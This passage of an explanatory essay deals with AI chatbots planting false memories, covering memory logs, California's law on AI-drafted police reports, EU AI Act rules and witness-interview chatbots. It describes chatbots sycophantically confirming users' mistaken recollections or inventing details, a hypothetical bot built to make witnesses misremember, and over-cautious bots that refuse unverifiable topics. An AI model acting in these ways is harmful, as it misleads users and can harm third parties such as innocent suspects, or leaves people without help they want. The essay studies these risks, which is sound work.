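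A safer design would store the user's first account word for word, including any doubts, with its date, and keep the model's additions in a separate field. The entry about the car accident would read "I think my uncle was driving, but it might have been my father", not "uncle was driving". The chatbot could quote the entry when the subject came up again. This wouldn't stop the man from forming a false memory, but he could see that the certainty hadn't come from him. No published experiment appears to have tested how such a log affects memory.

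### Laws and police practice in late 2026

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, covers police reports that officers write partly or fully with AI. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the system and what footage they gave it.

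Keeping the AI's first draft is useful because a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. But the law does not preserve the officer's own first version. An officer who reads a faulty draft and then signs it is in much the same position as the people misled about the road sign in the accident-summary experiment. The signature shows that the officer believes the report, but an officer with a false memory would believe it too. Requiring a short account from the officer before the software shows its draft would address this problem more directly.

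As of December 2026, there appears to be no law specifically about chatbots that interview witnesses. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has guidance that officers can use for a quick first interview at or near the scene. Dando and Adam could base ChatCharlie on this guidance because it consists largely of set questions. Rules on chatbots could reasonably start from the same guidance and add a ban on comments that confirm or dispute an answer. Jessica Karanian, one of the researchers behind the experiment that Tufts Now describes, has proposed a protocol in which interviewers end a first interview by warning witnesses about unreliable information they may encounter later. A chatbot could give the same warning at no extra cost.

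The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

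A company that built a chatbot to make witnesses misremember a crime could well break this rule, since the harm may fall on another person, such as an innocent suspect. But such cases are the rarest. In the most common cases, an ordinary chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken guess. That probably wouldn't break the rule, because the chatbot uses no purposeful technique and a false memory isn't in itself a decision.

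Another part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure made no meaningful difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It may have other benefits, but there is little reason to expect it to protect users' memories.

### What caution costs

A chatbot that refused to discuss anything it couldn't verify would plant few false memories, but it would be useless to the many people who want to talk about the past. Li and Lan name two AI tools, Memoro and DiaryMate, that help people record and recall their experiences, though such tools can also create false memories by editing, deleting or replacing information.

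Caution has fewer drawbacks if it applies only to what the model adds. When the woman who kept a diary with an AI asked whether it remembered her lemons, a good answer would have repeated what she had told it, with the date, and "I can't verify that" would have been a bad one. A chatbot can also respond warmly without supplying facts, for example by asking what a person remembers most about a holiday instead of describing the sunset.

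Tests of a safeguard should measure both how often the model adds something the user never said and how often it fails to return something the user did say. If they measured only the first, a developer could get a perfect score by switching the memory off. Bensal and colleagues measured both by requiring that a fix for sycophancy not reduce the model's accuracy on a test of ordinary conversational memory.

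Warnings have drawbacks too. People may stop noticing a banner they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosing a persuasive purpose also weakens chatbots that governments might use to give people accurate information. Developers could reduce these drawbacks by warning only the users at greatest risk, but researchers have not yet found a trait that reliably identifies them. Warning people when a false memory could do serious harm, such as when they are preparing a witness statement, would be more practical.

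The hardest case is the chatbot that plays a dead relative. Its users want it to talk about the past they shared with that person, but if it may only repeat what they have told it, it will soon run out of things to say. A developer could label invented memories, or let users choose whether the character may make things up. Either would weaken the illusion, and some people would rather have the invented memories.
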